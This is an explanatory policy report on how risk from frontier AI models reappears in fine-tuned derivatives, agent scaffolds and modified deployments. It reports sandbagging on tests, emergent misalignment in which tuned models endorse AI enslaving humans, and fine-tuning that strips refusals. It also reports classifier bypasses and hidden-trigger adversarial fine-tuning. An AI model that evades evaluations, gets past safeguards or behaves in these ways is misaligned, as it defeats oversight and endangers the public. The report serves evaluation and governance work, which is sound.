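# How frontier AI risk moves from evaluated models into fine-tunes, agent scaffolds and model combinations, and what bank regulation shows about drawing the line

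## What a pre-release evaluation tests and what people run

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Before releasing one, a developer tests whether it could help someone do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) often run their own tests. After release, people often use systems that differ from the tested model, such as a copy that someone has trained further, the same model inside a program that lets it browse the web and run code, or several models that pass work to one another. Any law that attaches duties to a tested model depends on how well the test results still apply to these later systems.

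### Weights and what surrounds them

A model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training means adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant and needs less computing.

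Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its original training used. Developers fine-tune their own models, and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it too. A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights through fine-tuning, editing or merging.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of other models keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests and receive answers. These developers can change the service or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

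The same difference determines which safeguards reach the user. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights. Filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the weights and work only where somebody operates them. A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine therefore gets the trained refusals but not the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans.

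A model usually runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A model in a scaffold that lets it plan and act over many steps is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

### One model, two products

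Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, show how much can depend on the parts outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the release, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, most interfaces send it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders, with the cyber classifiers off.

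In its launch post, Anthropic also announced a third arrangement for selected biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, again describes one model in two configurations.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model tasks that stand in for part of a harmful project. The model gets a fixed number of attempts, each with a fixed budget that may be set in turns (single steps in which the model acts and sees the result) or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

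ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each vulnerability, the model receives a faulty build of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to construct a working attack. Sixteen flags record how far it gets, and the highest show that an attacker could run any code. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability in each of two conditions, with 300 turns per trial. In one condition, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped before full success. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags without the prompting and 10.75 with it, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

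Prompting a model to continue is a mild form of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability a better setup would have shown. The 3% gain from the extra prompt does not show that this gap was small, because Anthropic used the benchmark's uniform scaffold rather than one built for its own model. UK AISI, which tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks, said that higher token limits would probably have improved performance.

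Developers use the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for a rule that if a measure of risk reaches a threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold, and that the developer should pause if they cannot. Most of the policies are less binding, using phrases like "may consider" for the significant steps.

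Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods, while one in the upper tier conducts whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier but added the new classifiers anyway because it scored so highly. On biology, the company judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The tests therefore settled whether to release the model and also shaped which customers would get it with which safeguards.

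### Capability, compliance and permissions

A test can measure three things, and much confusion about evaluations comes from treating them as one. Capability is what a system can do. Compliance and behaviour are what it will do: whether it answers harmful requests, and how it acts when nobody has asked for harm. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. Permissions are what its surroundings let it do, through the tools, accounts and data it can reach and the supervision over it. For example, an agent that is able and willing to empty a bank account cannot do so until someone gives it access to one.

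The figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separate capability from compliance fairly well. To test capability, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. To test compliance, the company sent Fable 5 harmful prompts in seven languages. About 3.1% of responses facilitated the harm when the model was used through the API with no standing instructions. With the same weights, the figure was about 1.5% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic supplies such instructions.

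Permissions are also a factor in the Firefox result, though a less visible one. The test measured the 88.4% success rate against the browser's JavaScript engine running without the process sandbox, a layer of defence that confines an attack on a real user's machine.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous tools if given them, and found that this propensity was largely unrelated to general capability, so a tester cannot infer one from the other. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had low propensity scores in standard tests, at 2.2% and 7.8%. Models with such low scores reached as high as 59.3% when they were under pressure and the task had no obvious signs of risk.

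All three quantities can change after the test. Capability rises when someone adds knowledge by fine-tuning, writes a better scaffold or pays for more computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and extra computing at the time of use, more than to larger models. People other than the developer can add some of both, at least if they have the weights.

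A model's compliance changes when fine-tuning weakens its trained refusals, and also when the developer adjusts the safeguards outside the weights. Anthropic made the second kind of change to Fable 5 within a month. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its classifiers and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both products, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more innocent requests during ordinary programming. When access returned on 1 July, the new classifier made the product respond differently from the one in the June test report.

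Permissions may be the easiest of the three to change, since a customer can connect an agent to a new database or payment system without modifying the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, notes that a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first assessment, which makes the earlier findings incomplete.

### Which one is "the evaluated model"?

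Anthropic evaluated both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It chose the version to suit each question and stated in the test report which one it had used.

| Version under test | Main tests | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 | UK AISI's simulated networks and other cyber tasks | Capability |
| An earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse | Expert trials on chemical and biological weapons; automated tests on known biological agents | Capability |
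| Final Mythos 5, safeguards off | Cyber tests; automated tests relevant to novel biological weapons | Capability |
| Fable 5, classifiers on | Harmful requests; attempts to get past the safeguards | Compliance |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | Public contest to get past the safeguards | Compliance |

There are good reasons to combine results from different models and versions. When a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, so they want a version that does not refuse. But some conclusions about the released models then rest on inference. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5; it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. The public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and only two successes, both on single, simpler tasks, but the contestants were attacking Opus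 4.8 rather than Fable. A separate private contest on Fable drew 2,000 submissions and no successes. UK AISI, working on Fable's final safeguards, found a way past them for single questions within a few hours, and about two days later could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent.

The test report contains no cyber capability scores for Fable 5, the product that most people could buy. Its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after 27 turns on average, and fired consistently across the other cyber tests. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers when the classifiers fire. That conclusion is reasonable for a customer who doesn't try to evade the classifiers, but it depends on the classifiers working. Somebody who stole Fable 5's weights would have the underlying model without them,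 and Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities in some such way.

### The claim and its two readings

Developers test a model before release and act on the results. This report examines the claim that these tests miss some of the risk the model makes possible, which then appears in systems that people build from the model afterwards.

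The claim needs cases in which the later system is more dangerous than the test indicated. A mismatch between test and use is not enough, because tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is in use. The "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is largely about systems that do impressively in tests and worse in real work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the questions, and results in one format could not predict the size of the difference.

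It can also be read in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is that the test measured the wrong thing. Testers examined a model that refuses harmful requests while people run a derivative that doesn't, or they examined answers to single questions while people run an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that tests through the bare API mischaracterise how safe a model will be as an agent. Measuring the original more carefully would not have helped. Somebody has to test the altered version, and the law has to specify who. A developer can do part of this work in advance with a tampering evaluation, which tests the model after someone has deliberately altered its weights as a hostile user might.

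On the other reading, the test measured the right thing but underestimated it. The ability was in the model's weights, but the evaluators brought out only part of it because they allowed too few attempts, set too small a budget or used a basic scaffold. The model may also have underperformed during the test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The developer can fix these problems by testing more thoroughly and leaving a margin for what the test missed, and lawmakers can keep their focus on the developer.

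Anthropic's cyber tests partly address the concern that pre-release evaluations test the wrong thing. Run with the safeguards off, they provide an estimate of what a person would gain by getting past Fable's classifiers. They don't establish an upper limit on what the model could do with further training or a better scaffold. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards may need updating as scaffolds improve, even if the model's own capabilities stay constant.

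Every set of rules has a perimeter, the line between what the rules cover and what they leave out, so it matters legally where the risk reappears. Bank regulation offers a comparison because its perimeter covered banks, much lending and funding moved to entities outside it, and regulators then tried several ways to reach that activity, with results now on record. The rules themselves drove part of that movement, an effect called leakage, whereas people fine-tune models and build agents for many reasons unrelated to regulation.

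## How fine-tuning changes what a model will do

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training and later learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. Refusals are much less durable, and a short run of further training can reverse them while leaving the knowledge in place.

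### Refusal as a thin layer

Early experiments showed how little this costs. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, they reported that ten explicitly harmful examples overrode many of the guardrails in both models. The job cost $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The tuned models also answered kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered, such as requests for malware. The researchers concluded that the training had exposed undesirable behaviour already in the models, rather than adding any. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists several similar results, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

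Those prices are for older and smaller models. Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group has fine-tuned a model, it can share the result with everyone else.

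A model whose refusals have weakened may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, separated these two explanations in eight open-weight chat models. For each original model, they built probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

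At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less clearly the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones just before the answer.

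This is good evidence that the models retained information about what counts as harmful, but weaker evidence about the exact mechanism, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a more mathematical argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition into refusal. If this account is right, refusals are easy to lose and also fairly easy to restore.

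### The safety gap

If fine-tuning changes compliance and leaves knowledge alone, then a test needs to measure the two separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, do this and multiply the results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazard-knowledge test × compliance rate

The accuracy figure comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The toolkit counts whichever of the four options the model rates most probable as its answer, so the score measures knowledge even in a model that would have refused to reply. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended harmful requests, with another AI model judging the replies. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model as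 released and the same model without its safeguards.

Suppose a model answers 75% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.04. Someone then removes its refusals, which lowers accuracy slightly to 74% and raises compliance to 95%. Its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.70, entirely because it complies more often.

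Dombrowski and colleagues measured this for Meta's Llama 3 family by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful examples. The table gives their biology results, with the products calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures.

| Llama model (parameters) | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Effective dangerous capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
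| 3.2, 1 billion | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3.1, 405 billion | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but it doesn't grow steadily with size. Both 70-billion-parameter models complied with many harmful requests before anyone altered them, so they had less refusal to remove. The figure after removal rises more steadily. A little over half of that rise comes from the larger models' greater knowledge, and the rest comes from their complying more often after the same treatment.

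With safeguards on, the smallest and largest Llama models look almost equally harmless, scoring 0.01 and 0.03. Without safeguards, the largest scores twice as high as the smallest. A developer who tests only the refusing versions would see almost no difference between them, and this error grows as models become more capable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family shows the same broad pattern, with the 72-billion-parameter model's score rising from 0.18 to 0.77 when safeguards are removed. The half-billion-parameter model refused so little to begin with that the extra training lowered its score.

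These numbers are better for comparing models than for estimating danger. Answering multiple-choice questions falls far short of making a weapon, and according to the paper, the product is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than innocent ones. Guessing alone would give an accuracy of 0.25. The measure also cannot exceed 1, so it could rise only a little for models much more capable than the largest Llama.

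### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a job better and have no interest in changing its refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data could weaken refusals anyway, and later work has confirmed this on newer models.

Cao and colleagues, who provide the most detailed figures, fine-tuned models on five common datasets with no harmful content. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions. Most of the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. On the seven main models, Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. A dataset of programming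 instructions weakened it in 15 of 21. The researchers also tried full fine-tuning on two of the models, which then complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which became 23 to 35 points more compliant after training on the mathematics. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning, reports that the same mathematics problems substantially damaged refusals in two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs. So the training recipe seems to matter as well as the data, and a customer can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe.

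Chance also affects how a fine-tuned model behaves. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times with different random starting conditions. Compliance differed by a median of 5 points between repeats, and by as much as 26. Testing one fine-tuned copy therefore does not establish how another will behave, even if both were trained on the same data.

Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour may not do much to preserve a model's refusals either. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on conversations in which every answer was safe, and many were explicit refusals. After training on only 50 such examples, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 74% of the harmful biology requests, up from none. The 405-billion-parameter model went from 3% to 60%. Tse and colleagues list this kind of erosion as an accident risk of open-weight release, so at least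 one major open-weight developer acknowledges the problem.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model acts when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, offering illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans.

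On selected questions, 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same fine-tuning. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

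In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not misbehave broadly, while the insecure-code models still refused most explicit harmful requests. Measuring the compliance rate, or the safety gap that depends on it, would therefore have largely missed the change.

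Later studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Each model's average score fell between 0.001, for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.565, for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size.

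The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether there is a threshold at 200 billion. Their insecure-code dataset also produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, which is consistent with the earlier failures on smaller models. Other training data has a stronger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

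The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' comparison were the least affected. Developers may be getting better at preventing the problem, but Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may instead reflect its unusual design, which leaves LoRA less to modify. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception, so a low average can hide a large change in one behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw its task performance still improving after misalignment appeared, and doubted that stopping early would be enough. Even in Schreiber and Goldstein's results,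 the early-stopped version of one of the two consistently affected models behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

Other remedies have a similar weakness. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25%. With 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. A fine-tuned model can therefore pass a standard safety test and later misbehave when a user's prompt resembles its training data.

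### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning services

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, and the developer trains the model and runs it on its own servers without giving the customer the weights. This gives the developer several chances to intervene.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft first scans the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as illicit advice and self-harm instructions, and blocks any model that fails too often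 in one of them. Neither list has a separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, though OpenAI's "illicit" category could cover both.

These checks can miss harmful fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look innocent, and that the tuned model may behave well in tests until it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case, in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a content filter would not have flagged them.

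*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from such results that restricting open weights does not fix the more fundamental vulnerability. That is right, but the paper understates what the provider can do about the vulnerability. The provider still runs the tuned model, so it can filter answers, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

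A provider can also stop selling fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice says that it closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without submitting data for checking. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective training can only make them harder to remove.

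### Whether testing without refusals is enough

If fine-tuning only removes refusals, it adds no ability, so a test that brings out the full ability of a non-refusing version also covers the fine-tuned derivative. For deliberate misuse, the Llama results largely support this argument. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on biology knowledge both before and after losing its safeguards. The developer must base its release decision on the test of the non-refusing version, and cannot count on refusals to reduce the risk once the weights are public.

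Anthropic's cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off meet the first condition, as do its tests on the earlier helpful-only version if that version was as capable as the final model. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and fine-tuned it for harmful uses before release. Other developers did less. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in 2025 and found that Meta had reported testing Llama for chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's brief safety tests on Qwen 2.5 appeared to have left the safeguards on, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

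Some ways of removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, although multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. A tester who relied on a damaged copy could underestimate what someone who removed refusals more carefully would get from the model.

The argument fails when fine-tuning adds knowledge or skill, and when it causes emergent misalignment. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the test questions, and removing its refusals did not produce the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code did. Only a test of the tuned model could have found the problem, and the test would have needed prompts resembling the training data. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could write such prompts because it has both the model and the data, but someone who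 downloads a fine-tuned model may have only the weights.

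## How further training changes what a model can do

Testing a version of a model that doesn't refuse can't reveal abilities that fine-tuning adds later. Anyone with the weights and enough money can use the methods developers use to improve their own models. Whether the original developer could have foreseen an added ability depends on where it comes from.

### Bringing out an ability and creating one

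Developers improve models after pre-training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, often described as imitation, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, often described as discovery, it produces its own answers, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that this division is too coarse. They distinguish elicitation, in which training makes a model do more reliably what it could already do, from creation, in which training makes it able to do something new. Either method can produce either result. The dividing line is the model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, searching and training. The word "practically" is needed because a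 language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. A model that solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training would now solve it about 96% of the time, but one that solved it once in a billion attempts would still succeed only about once in 45,000.

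Before this training, both models would almost certainly have failed a test that allowed ten attempts. A test that allowed several thousand would have revealed the ability in the first model but not in the second. More thorough testing of the original model can therefore, at least in principle, reveal abilities that later training would elicit.

Creation is much harder to foresee. According to Li and Liu, it can come from search, tools, new information or examples written by a stronger model. Somebody has to do the training and test the result to find out what these would add.

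Where the line between the two falls depends on the tester's budget. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a way to think about the problem rather than an exact measure. A large rise in a test score is not enough by itself to tell which of the two has happened.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. They describe their method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, enough to train it much further. The team then took the attacker's role and trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b,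 the larger of the two released models, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

They first trained away the refusals. The model then refused almost no harmful requests, and its general ability held up.

For biology, the researchers continued training the model with a web browser and a mix of public and internal question sets, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a computer terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks the security of a program or website to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

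Their main comparison was with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable released models at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
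| Tacit knowledge needed to make biological threats | 1 point higher |
| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Lower |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal on average |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on average. That fits OpenAI's own tests, but on SecureBio's tests the model matched o3.

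Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the model prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had added training data to address this weakness. In Li and Liu's terms, the biology result looks largely like elicitation, with help from a tool.

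Cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts. It also managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. The researchers were not surprised that training on security puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses, because they involve general agent skills, which gpt-oss had already practised extensively before the experiment.

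They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated from the scores on repeated attempts that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

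According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

The study gives a good estimate of what a well-funded attacker could have got out of gpt-oss in August 2025, but not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had already improved results by having agents delegate work to one another. An attacker could also resume pre-training with the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

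Later methods are a bigger problem because OpenAI cannot recall the weights. An attacker in late 2026 can use newer scaffolds and collect example solutions from models far stronger than the forerunner of o3, neither of which the August 2025 test could have included.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. They compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

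Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in basing release decisions on marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to add much risk. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A year later, further training produced a much larger increase in another open-weight family. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai states that the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training. It gives these scores:

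| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |

The score for finding vulnerabilities, measured on CyberGym, rose by about 7 percentage points, while scores for developing exploits, which are working attacks on vulnerabilities, more than doubled, and tripled on ExploitGym. The two rates of improvement are not strictly comparable because CyberGym left less room for improvement.

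The model card details the set-up of GLM-5.3's cyber tests but not of GLM-5.2's, so differences in testing could account for some of the increase. An independent evaluation suggests that most of the increase is real. In results published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

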